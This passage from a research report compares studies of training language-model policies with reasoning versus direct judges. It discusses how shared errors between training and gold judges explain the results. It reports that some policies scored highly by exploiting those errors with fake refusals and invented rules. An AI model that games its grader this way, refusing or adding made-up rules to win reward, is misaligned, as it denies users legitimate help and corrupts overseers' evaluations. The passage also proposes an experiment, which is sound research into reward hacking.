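Neither team tested this explanation, and no later test is known. It could explain why the October reasoning judges lacked the advantage that Meta's had, but not why they did worse than direct judges.

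The similarity between the training judge and the gold judge might explain both results, since in each study the highest-scoring policy had trained with the judge most like the one grading it. Meta's most successful judges imitated the gold judge's reasoning, while the October study's were smaller versions of a gold judge that doesn't reason. A policy trained with such a judge can score highly by exploiting errors that the two judges share, as Meta's highest-scoring policies did with fake refusals and invented rules. A repeated opening line is much weaker evidence of this kind of exploitation.

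An experiment could separate these explanations by using two gold judges on the same task, one direct and one that reasons. For each gold judge, researchers would train both direct and reasoning judges, then use each to train a policy. Where the gold judge's reasoning is available, they would train reasoning judges both with and without imitating it. If the kind of training judge that works better depends on the gold judge, similarity to the gold judge is the likely cause.
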